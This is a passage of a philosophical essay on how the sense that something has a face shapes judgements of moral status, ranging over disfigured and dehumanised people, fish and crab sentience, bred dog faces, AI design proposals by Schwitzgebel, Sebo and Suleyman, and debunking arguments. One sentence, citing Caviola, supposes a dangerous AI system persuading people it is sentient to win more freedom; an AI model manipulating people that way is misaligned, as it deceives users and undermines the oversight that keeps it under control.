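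Disfigurement can also change how people respond to a face. Franziska Hartung and colleagues, in *Behavioural and neural responses to facial disfigurement* (2019), tested 79 people and found that they implicitly associated disfigured faces with bad qualities. The researchers then scanned 31 people looking at photographs of patients before and after treatment. The disfigured faces produced less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which Hartung and colleagues interpret as a sign of suppressed empathy. That interpretation is uncertain because the region has many functions. If it is correct, people felt less empathy for the same patient before treatment than after, even though the patient may have needed it more before.

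### What M could not see

For their 2006 brain-imaging study *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low*, the psychologists Lasana Harris and Susan Fiske showed ten people 48 photographs of members of different social groups. The researchers measured activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is usually active when people think about other people. Photographs of every kind of group activated it except those of groups that people tend to find both hostile and incompetent, such as homeless people and drug addicts. Those photographs instead activated regions associated with disgust. Pictures of objects, shown to another 12 people, did not activate the medial prefrontal cortex either.

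The study doesn't establish that people see the homeless as things, though it is often taken to show this. The sample was so small that a weak response could have gone undetected. The region is also involved in many kinds of thinking, so its inactivity doesn't show that participants thought "this is not a person". Nobody in the study had to say whether a homeless man can suffer, and presumably they would all have said that he can.

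Harris and Fiske also found that the effect was easy to change. In a 2007 follow-up study, they asked participants to guess a person's age or what food the person would like. The food question brought back activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, even when the person belonged to one of the despised groups. To answer it, participants had to imagine the homeless man as somebody with tastes of his own.

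Gaita describes a failure that such a question might not correct. In *A Common Humanity*, a woman he calls M, who is grieving for her dead child, watches a television documentary about the Vietnam War in which Vietnamese women mourn theirs. At first she seems to feel for them, but then she says it is different for them, because they can simply have more. M knows that these women love their children and are in pain, but she can't see that their grief could go as deep as hers. Gaita compares the way their faces look to her with the blacked-up caricatures of the *Black and White Minstrel Show*. He says nobody could cast a face like that as Othello, because it could not express anything deep enough.

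Gaita thinks M is blind to something in plain view, and that learning another fact about the women would not help her see it. If someone told her that one of them had wept for a year, she could accept this and still hear the weeping as shallow. This is persuasive as a description of M, who resembles Cavell's viewer who sees only the duck.

But M also gets facts wrong. Someone who sees only the duck is not wrong about the lines on the page, whereas M is wrong about how much these women have lost and how badly they suffer. The mistake is clearer in Gaita's other example, James Isdell, an official in Western Australia responsible for taking children of mixed descent away from their Aboriginal mothers. Isdell dismissed the mothers' grief as momentary and wrote, "They soon forget their offspring." This claim about what the mothers would remember was false, as any of those who grieved for the rest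 of their lives could have told him. M's blindness is a failure of seeing, as Gaita says, but what she fails to see is a fact about other people's lives.

### Fish, crabs and dinner

With animals, the feeling fades in a fairly regular pattern. For *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (2019), Aurélien Miralles, Michel Raymond and Guillaume Lecointre showed about 3,500 people pairs of photographs of living things and asked which of the two they felt better able to understand emotionally, and which they would save if both were in danger of death. The longer ago a species had separated from our ancestors, the less empathy it received, until the scores levelled off at a minimum. Compassion followed much the same pattern.

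A defender of the feeling might say that an accurate response would look roughly like this, since we know that humans can suffer, and animals built more like us are more likely to suffer too. But evolutionary distance is a crude guide. Octopuses and oysters are both molluscs, equally distant from us, yet the case for sentience in octopuses is far stronger. In *A Walk Along the Edge*, the first chapter of *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch distinguishes the real boundary between sentient and non-sentient beings from the point where people begin to have serious doubts. He warns that our confidence might systematically fail to track the real boundary.

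Fish are a good test because their faces show so little. A trout can't scream or frown, and it has no eyelids to screw shut. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon, Victoria Braithwaite and Michael Gentle injected trout in the lips with bee venom or dilute acid. The fish rocked from side to side and took much longer to start eating again than fish injected with salt water. The fish given acid also rubbed their lips on the gravel. In further work, Sneddon found that morphine reduced this behaviour.

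Some scientists, including Brian Key, still argue that fish can't feel pain because they have no cerebral cortex. Doctors had made a similar argument about newborns, and Anand and Hickey answered it by showing that a newborn's cortex is already working. That answer doesn't work for fish, so the dispute is about whether pain requires a cortex. Birch notes that people who accept sentience in birds already accept that a brain organised quite differently from ours can produce it. He thinks the evidence for sentience in fishes is strong.

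A crab's face is even less informative. In *Shock avoidance by discrimination learning in the shore crab*, Barry Magee and Robert Elwood (2013) let crabs choose between two dark shelters, which crabs like, and gave them electric shocks in one. After two shocks, crabs were much more likely to try the other shelter. A simple reflex doesn't easily explain this, though it doesn't prove that the shocks hurt. Birch led a team that reviewed more than three hundred studies of animals such as crabs, lobsters and octopuses for the British government. The team recommended that animal welfare law cover these animals, and Parliament included them in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022.

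Wanting to eat an animal may also suppress the feeling. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) mentions research linking meat-eating with denying that animals have the mental states needed for suffering. People may choose to eat the animals they already believe feel least, but experiments suggest that choosing to eat an animal also leads people to believe it feels less.

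In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Brock Bastian, Steve Loughnan and colleagues asked meat-eaters to rate the minds of a cow and a sheep. The participants attributed less mind to an animal when they read that it would be killed for food than when they read that it would live on a farm. Boyka Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) told people about a tree kangaroo in Papua New Guinea, an animal few of them were likely to have views about. Describing it as food, whether or not humans had killed it, was enough to make people think it less able to suffer, even though the description couldn't have changed its nervous system.

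A diner who looks at a crab in a restaurant tank and feels nothing has therefore learned very little about whether it can suffer. He is hungry, the crab has no expression he can read, and their lineages split at least 560 million years ago, so he would probably feel nothing even if it could suffer.

The absence of a feeling can still be evidence in some cases. A woman who has stroked her dog's ears every evening for years, without ever sensing that it minded, has good reason to believe that it doesn't. Hurt dogs usually yelp or pull away. She also knows this dog well enough to notice subtler signs, whereas the diner has no such experience with crabs.

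### Does closer attention correct these mistakes?

People who trust the sense of a face can reply that in most of these cases nobody looked properly. They can add that closer attention, guided by concern, is a trained form of the same response and corrected many of the errors.

The history of infant pain partly supports them. In the 1980s some doctors thought it was generally assumed that newborns barely felt pain. In an editorial accompanying Anand and Hickey's review, Anne Fletcher asked by whom. "Certainly not by those of us at the bedside," she wrote, because they saw babies flinch from procedures and turn away from bright lights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Researchers Study Babies’ Sensitivity to Pain* (1987). Anand's own research began when he was a junior doctor and noticed that his tiny patients kept coming back from surgery with grey skin and weak pulses. He wondered what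 was happening to them and got permission to follow them into the operating room, according to an account by Annie Murphy Paul quoted in Isegoria's *First Ache* (2008).

But noticing wasn't enough to answer his question. Grey skin and a weak pulse are signs of illness, and a baby can be ill without being in pain. Even after careful observation, he was surprised to find that babies had three times the metabolic stress response of adults, according to Washington University School of Medicine's *Kanwaljeet S. Anand Oral History*. He also warned that premature babies may be too weak to cry or flinch, and that a tube in the throat can silence them. A sympathetic nurse would therefore be most likely to miss pain in the smallest and sickest babies. She could have learned almost nothing from her sympathy in the operating room, where a drug had paralysed them.

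With training, people can learn to notice signs of pain they would otherwise miss. Anand and Hickey cite studies in which trained observers reliably distinguished cries of pain from cries of hunger or fear. Ruth Grunau, in *Personal perspectives*, describes how she and Kenneth Craig developed the Neonatal Facial Coding System, which breaks a newborn's reaction to pain into specific facial movements. Dale Langford and colleagues later did something similar for mice, whose faces most people find blank. Their Mouse Grimace Scale, published in 2010, scores changes in the eyes, nose, cheeks, ears and whiskers. Mice in pain scored higher, and painkillers lowered their scores.

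This is the best evidence for the reply, but it also shows why the training can be trusted. Researchers could check what they saw in a face against something else, because they knew which babies had just had a needle in the heel and which mice had received a painkiller. Without such a check, a person might train himself for years to see sorrow in dolls. The training also doesn't need to produce a feeling. A technician can count narrowed eyes and flattened ears while thinking about something else, and his scores may be just as good. Concern probably led researchers to study newborns' eyebrows, but it didn't make the results reliable.

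Looking harder at Bainbridge's face would probably not have revealed that she was aware. A brain scan gave the first indication, and her own recovery and testimony confirmed it. Staff at a home where she later stayed deserve some credit for paying attention, because they asked for the tests that showed her abilities were normal, but by then she could already spell out words. She said afterwards that the tests had shown people she was not stupid, so it seems that some people had still been underestimating her.

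M is the hardest case for anyone who relies on measurements and testimony alone. A Vietnamese mother could tell M what the loss had done to her life, and M might hear it as the kind of thing such women say. Bainbridge's words persuaded people because nobody doubted that a young Englishwoman could mean them. Testimony can correct only a listener who is willing to take it seriously, and Gaita can fairly say that this willingness is part of what M lacks. She might acquire it more easily by spending time with one of the mothers, or by reading a novel, than by looking at stress hormone measurements.

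The crab's case differs from that of the Vietnamese mothers, though. We already know that the women in the documentary can grieve, and M has to learn to take this in. We are still trying to find out whether the crab suffers at all. Magee and Elwood must have been curious about crabs to investigate this, but their evidence came from recording which shelter each crab entered, and someone who felt nothing for crabs could have recorded that just as accurately.

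## Faces and expressions made to move us

People chose the features of pugs and companion robots, often for the feelings those features produce, whereas nobody designed the crab's face to please or fool a diner. When people select for such cues, the cues can appear without any morally relevant capacity, or can mislead us about what an animal is experiencing.

### Sad eyebrows

Dogs can raise the inner ends of their eyebrows, which makes their eyes look larger and gives them an expression much like human sadness. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, proposed that dogs evolved this ability because people favoured those that made the expression. They dissected the heads of six dogs and four wolves and found that the facial muscles were much the same except around the eyes. The muscle that lifts the inner eyebrow was routinely present in the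 dogs, while the wolves typically had only a few scattered fibres. In a second comparison, strangers filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each. The dogs made the movement a median of ten times and the wolves twice, and only dogs made it at the highest intensities.

An earlier study by Bridget Waller and others suggests how such a preference might work. The more frequently shelter dogs raised their inner eyebrows, the sooner they were adopted, and no other facial movement had this effect. The dogs that waited longer presumably needed homes just as much.

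Later dissections have weakened the claim that domestication produced the muscle. *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too* (Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues, 2024) reports that it is well developed in coyotes, and suggests that the muscle is old and that wolves lost it while dogs kept it. *Beyond Domestication* (De Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues, 2026) reports it in all 12 animals examined from four South American species, whose lineage separated from that of dogs and wolves some nine or ten million years ago. Domestication therefore probably didn't produce the muscle, though people may still have favoured dogs that used it a lot.

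The movement may not express sadness either. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which dogs got food either from an attentive person or from a machine with nobody present. The dogs raised their eyebrows more when nobody was there, and 94 per cent of the time their eyebrows moved together with their eyes. A shelter visitor who thinks she sees a sad dog may only be seeing a dog look around. She may be wrong about what the dog feels even though she is right that it is somebody.

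### Flat faces

Breeders have changed the faces of pugs and bulldogs much more drastically. In *That brachycephalic look*, Paul, Packer and colleagues (2023) measured photographs of adult dogs from 42 breeds. Breeds with shorter muzzles had taller foreheads and larger eyes for the size of their faces, both part of Lorenz's baby schema. Their noses were not significantly smaller.

Dogs with short muzzles have short skulls, but their tongues and soft palates have not shrunk to match and can block the airway. British researchers measured the breathing of pugs, French bulldogs and English bulldogs and found that about half the dogs had the resulting disorder. Affected dogs snore, wheeze and tire easily.

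*Italians Can Resist Everything, Except Flat-Faced Dogs!* (Cannas, Palestrini and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 320 owners of flat-faced dogs, 77.5 per cent of whom said they had known about the breathing disorder before they got their dog. Nearly all liked the flat face. When asked what they loved, 93 per cent mentioned cuteness, 89 per cent a human-like face and 65 per cent a look that made them feel protective. Four in five rated their own dog's health as good or excellent.

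Some owners find the disorder's symptoms, such as snoring and wheezing, "charming" or normal for the breed, according to earlier studies cited by Proschowsky, Springer and colleagues (2025) in *Perception of dog health and attitudes towards BOAS grading among Danish owners*. In their own survey of 452 people with French bulldogs, 56 per cent said that the breed was less healthy than others, yet 64 per cent thought their own dog was healthier than other French bulldogs. Many of these owners were too optimistic, unless the survey happened to reach people with unusually healthy dogs. But owners whose dogs had more health problems were less keen to get another.

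Pug owners are right to see their dogs as moral patients, and they love them and often spend a great deal on their care. But their affection is partly a response to the shape of the pug's face, and demand for that shape leads breeders to produce more dogs that struggle to breathe. So people can be right that an animal has moral status and still harm animals like it by favoring a certain kind of face.

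People don't seem to need the extreme face to love the dog. *A solution right under our nose?* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) compared 51 pugs with 99 crosses between pugs and either beagles or Jack Russell terriers. The crosses had longer muzzles and wider nostrils, and fewer of them had disorders of the lungs and airways, eyes, skin or joints. Their owners felt about as close to them as pug owners did to their pugs.

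### Matching the feeling to the thing

If designers can shape what people feel about a machine, perhaps they have a duty to make those feelings fit what the machine is. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza suggested this briefly in 2015, and *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo 2025) develops it in detail. Under this policy, designers should make artefacts that draw emotional reactions appropriate to the artefacts' real capacities and moral status. A machine that can't feel anything shouldn't make its users feel that they are hurting it, and if engineers ever build one that can suffer, its users should find its suffering hard to ignore.

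The policy concerns emotions as well as beliefs because emotions tend to move people to act. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a machine with an expressive face and voice, labeled "I am not sentient." A user may believe the label and still feel that someone is there, as the owner of the old doll does.

Overshooting, as they call it, is the emotional counterpart of over-attribution. Their example is a parent who feels inclined to buy luxury features for a chatbot companion when the children need emergency dental care. Overshooting can also happen with a being that does have moral status. If a machine had a mouse's mind but acted like a person, its users would be right to care about it but would give it things only a person needs.

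Attachment to an object needn't be a mistake. People weep at films and mourn characters in video games, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo think someone could mourn an AI companion in the same way. But ordinary attitudes need to return when the fiction ends. Someone who cried over a chatbot should be able to cancel the subscription the next day without feeling that they have killed someone.

Undershooting is the emotional counterpart of under-attribution. Suppose an AI system has the full range of human feeling, including joy and grief, along with friendships and plans for its life. A company houses it in a bland box that communicates only by text. It badly wants to live, but it can only display "Deleting the program will cancel all ongoing tasks. Continue? Y/N". Schwitzgebel and Sebo hope that few people would kill a pleading child to raise their own salary from $100,000 to $110,000. They fear that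 many more would press Y, even after being told that the box was a person.

A design can also draw the wrong kind of reaction, which Schwitzgebel and Sebo call hitting the wrong target. Suppose a company's digital assistants have human-like needs and long for rest. The company finds that they are more productive if they hide this, so it designs them to express satisfaction at working 168 hours a week and to turn down any offer of a weekend off. Well-meaning users would keep them working. Schwitzgebel and Sebo compare this with animals that people have bred for looks or usefulness, including flat-faced dogs.

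A face and a voice would help the system in the box, because it has no way to show what it feels. The assistant may already have a charming voice, and making it more expressive would only make the deception more convincing. Its users need expressions that depend on its actual state, as a dog's yelp depends on the state of the dog.

### When nobody knows what would match

To follow the policy, a designer has to know the machine's moral status, and people disagree about that. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The median researcher put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 1 per cent, and the median member of the public put it at 5 per cent. For 2100, the medians were 70 and 60 per cent. Answers varied widely within each group, and both groups were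 unsure whether anyone would be able to tell if an AI system had subjective experience.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that a system's design should reflect the uncertainty about its moral status. A system that is more likely to matter could have more of the features that draw empathy, such as a face and a voice. The design should leave users unsure whether the system matters, rather than convinced that it has some middling status between a toaster and a child. It should also reflect which capacities are in doubt. If a system probably has goals of its own but probably can't feel, it should come across as an agent but not as something that suffers.

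Such a design seems unlikely to work, because a face doesn't express a probability. A user will probably either feel that someone is there or not. Schwitzgebel and Sebo recognise that a half-human face may just look creepy. In *AI systems must not confuse users about their sentience or moral status*, Schwitzgebel gives simpler advice, which is to avoid, as far as possible, creating systems whose moral status is unclear. That would spare designers the problem, but only if they can tell in advance which systems those will be, and if their competitors hold back too.

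Wrongly attributing sentience to machines and wrongly denying it also have different consequences. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) lists the risks of believing that machines without feelings are sentient. People might divert money and effort from humans and animals, or oppose safety measures as a kind of brainwashing. A dangerous system might persuade people that it was sentient in order to win more freedom. If people instead dismissed machines that were sentient, billions of them might suffer, and their suffering could exceed all that humans have inflicted so far.

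Schwitzgebel and Sebo distinguish two reasons a designer might adjust how a machine appears to users. A designer who knows that users read too much into chatbots can tone down the human touches so that users respond accurately. A designer might instead want an inaccurate response because it is safer, for example by making a persuasive chatbot seem to have less of a mind than it does so that nobody follows its advice to harm themselves. Schwitzgebel and Sebo regard this second approach as arguably a kind of deception, and leave open whether it is justified. Users could not then treat their own reactions to such a machine as evidence about it.

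People's reactions are also already biased towards big eyes, fur and symmetrical features, so the quickest way to win sympathy for a sentient machine is to give it those. Schwitzgebel and Sebo compare this with a society that looks down on left-handed people. It could tell them to pretend to be right-handed, but it would do better to get rid of the prejudice. If a bank's fraud detection system ever came to have moral status, a puppy's face would be of no use to it and would mislead people about what it needed.

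They suggest a short-term compromise, such as combining a face and voice with shifting, shapeless features, while people work on the prejudice itself over a longer period. This compromise could make the prejudice harder to overcome, because if every machine that mattered had something like a face, people would have even more reason to think that things without faces don't matter. That would be bad for animals such as crabs, which won't be given more appealing faces.

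Designers could also correct a mismatch by changing the being instead of its appearance, but that would sometimes be monstrous. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a violent video game whose characters scream convincingly but feel nothing. Making the characters able to suffer would make their screams accurate, but every copy sold would then contain thousands of victims. They also imagine a gentle game with happy, sentient characters whom players take for empty puppets. Deleting the characters' feelings would make the players right, but it would wipe out everyone in the game. The policy therefore can't be designers' only rule.

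### Machines that don't seem to be anyone

In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), then head of Microsoft's AI division, argues that companies should avoid building what he calls "Seemingly Conscious AI". He thinks engineers could soon create it by combining fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory and claims about inner experience. He says there is "zero evidence" that today's systems are conscious. But some people would believe such AI was conscious and campaign for its rights, which he thinks would distract from the needs of humans and animals and divide society further.

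He wants companies to build AI that is as useful as possible and shows as few signs of consciousness as possible. It shouldn't say that it suffers, feels shame or wishes to live independently. Designers should also build in moments that break the illusion by reminding users what they are talking to. In an article published by IBM, Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at the company, takes a similar view of the danger. She thinks nobody can test for consciousness from outside, and that perceiving AI as conscious would not help humanity.

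For a machine that has no moral status, Suleyman's rule is close to what emotional alignment requires. The two proposals differ when a machine might have moral status. Schwitzgebel and Sebo published their paper a month before Suleyman's essay, so they weren't answering him, but their bland box is an objection to his rule, because people would mistreat a sentient system without knowing it if the system never showed any sign of feeling. Suleyman can reply that nobody has built such a system, and that he would change his mind if the facts changed. But his rule would make it harder for users to notice that the facts had changed. The gaming problem also applies in reverse, since a system that engineers have trained to deny having feelings gives no better evidence than one that has learned from human writing to claim them.

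Suleyman also wants to keep most of the features he lists as ingredients of apparent consciousness. He says memory, planning and the ability to act independently will make AI valuable to billions of people. His rule therefore mainly removes the outward signs of consciousness. That is harmless if moral status depends on sentience and these systems have none. But if agency is enough for moral status, as Mogensen thinks it might be, companies following the rule could build beings with aims of their own and remove only the features that might have led people to notice their moral status.

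Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, give a different reason not to strip out every expression. They argue that an emotional expression is a request as well as a report of a state. Someone who shouts is asking people to back off, and someone who cries is asking for help. They imagine a robot programmed to frown and then attack whoever is nearest. Anyone who sees it frown should back away, whether or not it is angry. So an expression can be worth heeding without being sincere. This is a modest point against Suleyman, since a flashing red light would give the same warning without suggesting that the robot was conscious.

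McGuinness writes in *Building Seemingly Conscious AI* that some readers dismissed the essay as self-interested. A company that sells assistants would find it convenient if nobody worried about the assistants' welfare. But a company that sells companions may profit from making them seem as alive as possible. Since both sides have commercial motives, we can't use those motives to decide who is right.

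### Rules so far

Developers have taken different approaches. In August 2025, Suleyman called work on the welfare of AI models "premature, and frankly dangerous". That same month, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, had written in June that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without implying that it had an inner life. Legislators have concentrated on disclosure. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind children of this at least every three hours. The European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty to inform. Schwitzgebel and Sebo's labelled machine suggests that such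 notices may not change how people feel about a chatbot, even if they correct false beliefs about it.

In some countries, the law now limits the breeding of dogs whose appealing faces can harm their health. Proschowsky and colleagues report that since July 2025 Denmark has allowed breeders to use only those pugs and bulldogs that have no breathing disorder or a mild one, as judged by a vet before and after a short exercise test. Norway's Supreme Court has ruled that further breeding of cavalier King Charles spaniels from the present gene pool violates the country's Animal Welfare Act. These measures were possible because vets can check how a dog's face affects its health. Regulators have no comparable test for whether a chatbot's voice suggests more or less than is going on inside it.

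### Kicking the robot dog

People may have a reason not to be rough with a machine even when they know it feels nothing. One possible reason draws on Kant's worry that cruelty to animals makes people cruel to one another. In his lectures on ethics, he said that a man who shoots his old dog when it can no longer earn its keep breaches no duty to the dog but damages his own humanity. The robotics researcher Kate Darling applied this thought to lifelike machines in *The New Breed* (2021). As Schwitzgebel and Sebo summarise her suggestion, people who get used to being callous towards such machines might become callous towards humans and animals, even if they know that the machines don't matter.

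People may learn to ignore their sympathy through practice. If a child often hears a toy robot whimper, feels a pang, and stamps on its foot again anyway, he may get better at ignoring such pangs in general. Schwitzgebel and Sebo take this as a further reason not to design robots that provoke more sympathy than their moral status warrants. If a robot begs every evening to stay switched on, a family has to either give in or practise ignoring pleas.

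Whether this happens is a question for psychologists, and Schwitzgebel and Sebo say it needs more research. In a 2015 experiment, Darling and two colleagues asked people to hit small insect-like robots with a mallet. People with more empathic concern hesitated longer, particularly if the robot was introduced with a name and a story. This suggests kind people are gentler with robots, but it doesn't show that hitting robots erodes kindness.

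Evidence from related subjects doesn't help much more. In 1999, Arnold Arluke and others compared the criminal records of 153 people who had abused animals with those of 153 of their neighbours. The abusers were much more likely to have committed violent crimes, but also property and drug crimes, and the cruelty did not generally come before the violence. So the cruelty looks more like part of a wider pattern of bad behaviour than like training for worse behaviour. In 2019, Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein found no link between how much British teenagers played violent video games and how aggressively they behaved. But a game is different from a robot that whimpers on the kitchen floor, and players usually know that the game is fiction.

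Surgeons, and parents who hold a screaming toddler still for a vaccination, also override the response every day without turning cruel. But they have a good reason, and they usually still care about the person. The child stamping on the robot is practising something different, because he ignores its whimper for fun. Parents who stop him are sensible even if the evidence is weak, because he gives up very little by being gentle.

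Kant's argument, applied to robot dogs, does not depend on their moral status. If researchers found that children who kick robot dogs become kinder to real ones, perhaps because kicking the robots satisfies the urge, the argument would support giving every child a robot dog to kick. If the robots could suffer, this would be a terrible thing to do to them, but the argument does not take their suffering into account.

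## How far the feeling should change a judgement

Parents can stop a child from kicking a robot dog without deciding whether the dog feels anything, but the diner will find it harder to order the crab without considering whether it can suffer. If his daughter's sense that there is somebody in the tank is evidence that it can, he should be more reluctant to order it, and he needs some idea of how much more.

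One answer is that he should ignore her feeling altogether. He might reach this conclusion through a debunking argument, an argument that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with its truth.

### The case for ignoring it

Applied to the sense of a face, the argument goes like this:

1. People sense a face in something because of cues such as large eyes, a rounded head or a gaze that seems to follow them.
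2. These cues do not track any morally relevant capacity.
3. If a belief comes from a cause that does not track the truth, anyone who learns this is no longer justified in holding the belief.
4. So a person who knows about the cues, and who believes that something has moral status only because it seems to have a face, is not justified in believing it.

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls a process "off track" if it doesn't track the truth, as when someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Since every belief has causes, he requires a debunking argument to show that an off-track process explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for anything that does track the truth. If Einstein had been a better musician, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that is no objection to relativity. Kahane also mentions a suggestion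 that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease started him thinking, he may have gone on to find good reasons for his views.

Kahane complains that evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs usually fall far short of the empirical detail they need. The argument about faces has more of that detail, because psychologists can change a cue and see the feeling change, as they did when they made infants' faces rounder in photographs. But such experiments show only that a cue contributes to the feeling. The students in that study would presumably have wanted to look after the narrow-faced infants too, and they may have been responding partly to the fact that these were babies.

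Some of the cues track a morally relevant capacity and others don't. So the argument works against a man who infers from his car's big headlights that it has feelings, but not against a woman who infers from her dog's yelp that she has hurt it. In *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology*, Kelly recommends this piecemeal approach, asking of each psychological mechanism whether it is a bad guide in the area where people are relying on it. He doesn't think an evolutionary explanation is discrediting in itself.

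When the argument succeeds, it shows that a belief is unjustified, not that it is false. The doll's owner has seen inside its head, so she knows that nobody is looking at her. She couldn't have learned this from a theory about why glass eyes affect people.

As Kahane points out, both sides of a dispute can be open to debunking explanations. The diner may be sure that crabs hardly matter compared with people, but this conviction could also have suspicious causes. Jaquet argues in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism* that most people who eat meat think needless harm to animals is wrong, yet regularly cause it. Jaquet thinks they believe human interests matter much more than similar animal interests largely because this belief eases the conflict. Hill and Bertrand (2020) reply in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?* that people may have ranked humans above animals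 already, and that the conflict only strengthens the ranking. If they are right, Jaquet has found something that influences the belief but doesn't explain it.

Jaquet's *Speciesism and Tribalism* traces the same belief mainly to people's tendency to favour their own group. This tendency evolved for reasons unrelated to moral truth, and it has also produced many false moral beliefs, including racist ones. The second objection is more useful because it rests on a record of mistakes. We can also check how often the sense of a face has been wrong, at least where we have some other way of finding out whether the thing has a mind.

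### Does the argument prove too much?

The best-known debunking argument in recent ethics is about runaway trolleys. Most people would throw a switch to divert a trolley from five people towards one, but would not push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, draws on brain-imaging research by Joshua Greene to argue that the difference lies in our emotions. For most of human history, people could hurt one another only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. They evolved a strong reaction to that kind of violence and none to throwing switches. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago.

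Someone could make a similar argument about the sense that something has a face. We evolved to respond to eyes and cries because the things around us that had them were alive, so our reluctance to put a thumb in a doll's eye is no more significant than our reluctance to push the stranger.

But concern about suffering has evolved causes too. An animal that didn't mind injury would soon die, and parents who didn't mind their children's pain would have left fewer descendants. Kahane thinks the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad are among the most obvious candidates for evolutionary debunking. The capacity view, at least in Singer's version, rests on those beliefs. If an evolutionary origin discredits the daughter's tenderness towards the crab, it may also discredit the principle Singer would use to decide what we owe the crab.

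Singer anticipates a similar worry, that rejecting all our intuitions would make us moral sceptics. He answers that some moral judgements are not evolved reactions. The judgement that one death is less tragic than five may be closer to a "rational intuition", since evolution gave us no general love of mankind that could have produced it.

Kahane is not persuaded. He imagines a man who feels driven to count the blades of grass in his backyard. A visitor tells him that his backyard isn't special, and that if he counts any grass he ought to count all the grass in the world. This removes an arbitrary limit, but if counting the grass in one backyard is pointless, so is counting the rest. Similarly, if evolution undermines our concern for our own children, we can't justify that concern by extending it to everybody.

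*Evolution and impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) presents this as a dilemma for Singer and his co-author Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, who use evolution to argue against favouring ourselves and those close to us. If their argument succeeds, we must also give up the conviction that suffering is bad, so if we can defend that conviction, their argument fails.

One reply to such sweeping doubt is that we know some moral truths, for instance that it is wrong to set fire to cats for fun, and may be surer of them than of any premise in an argument against them. Kahane mentions this reply but warns that the sense of certainty might also have a debunking explanation. Still, if a philosopher concluded from a theory about our ancestors that there was nothing wrong with burning cats, it would be sensible to doubt the theory first. If so, a moral conviction can be reasonable before we have checked where it came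 from, which is part of what people who trust the sense of a face have wanted to say.

Kahane also points out that evolutionary debunking works only against people who think moral truth is independent of our attitudes. If our responses help to create moral status, there is no independent fact for them to get wrong. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can therefore ignore much of this dispute. But this isn't much of an advantage, because their view protects our responses from debunking only to the extent that it makes mistakes impossible.

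### Evidence of fact and evidence of value

The argument is less destructive if we separate whether the crab is in pain from whether its pain is bad. Kahane's version allows for this distinction, because he assumes that evolution gave us eyes and ears that track facts, and denies only that evolution tracks truths about value.

The ability to detect minds may be more like eyesight than like a moral principle. It would have helped our ancestors by letting them judge accurately whether a baby was hungry or what a leopard was about to do. Natural selection may also have biased it towards false alarms, since failing to notice a crocodile is far more dangerous than mistaking a log for one. Kelly says that disgust has this bias because it evolved to protect people from poisons and parasites. A similar bias in detecting minds would help to explain why people see faces in tomatoes.

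Researchers can test how well the feeling detects sentience without questioning whether pain is bad. If they find that headlights mislead people, we should trust headlights less as a sign of sentience, but this wouldn't bear on the ethics of suffering. So someone who criticises the feeling only as a detector of sentience can still hold the capacity view.

If evolution has undermined our reasons for thinking that pain is bad, then neither the daughter nor Singer has a reason to protect a crab that can suffer. This argument undermines both positions equally, so it can't help us choose between them.

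Some uses of intuition concern only value, as with Mogensen's intuition about Chalmers's unfeeling Vulcans. A critic might say that Mogensen is moved by how much Vulcans resemble people, but no experiment on imaginary beings could settle this. We can only check how well his intuition fits our other moral convictions, whereas we can also check an intuition about the crab by studying the animal.

### The wisdom of repugnance

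The American bioethicist Leon Kass claims similar authority for a less attractive feeling, repugnance. He argued for a ban on human cloning after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass (1998) admits that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now calmly accept some things that used to revolt them. But he thinks that in crucial cases repugnance expresses "deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". He asks whether anyone can fully explain what is horrifying about father-daughter incest, mutilating a corpse or eating human flesh, and whether failing to explain it would make the horror suspect. He concludes that widespread revulsion is evidence of a violation unless someone shows otherwise, and that the burden of argument falls on those who call it timidity or superstition. He writes, "Shallow are the souls that have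 forgotten how to shudder," which is close to calling his opponents soul-blind.

In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2004) argues that Kass faces a dilemma. People have felt disgust at Jews, mixed-race couples, and disabled people in public. If Kass says that this disgust was wise, his position is appalling. If he says that it was not, he needs a criterion for telling wise disgust from unwise disgust, and he doesn't supply one. Nussbaum adds that condemning most of his examples takes no special wisdom, because rape and murder plainly harm someone.

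Morally irrelevant things can also produce disgust. In *Reasons, Reflection, and Repugnance*, McConnell and Kennett describe one experiment in which people sitting at a filthy desk judged others more harshly, and another in which people did so after being hypnotised to feel disgust at a neutral word. McConnell and Kennett advise caution about these results, but they also give a historical example. In 1912 Viscount Helmsley told the House of Commons that women's use of force to win the vote was "little short of nauseating". Conservatives today might still object to the property damage, but few would be nauseated.

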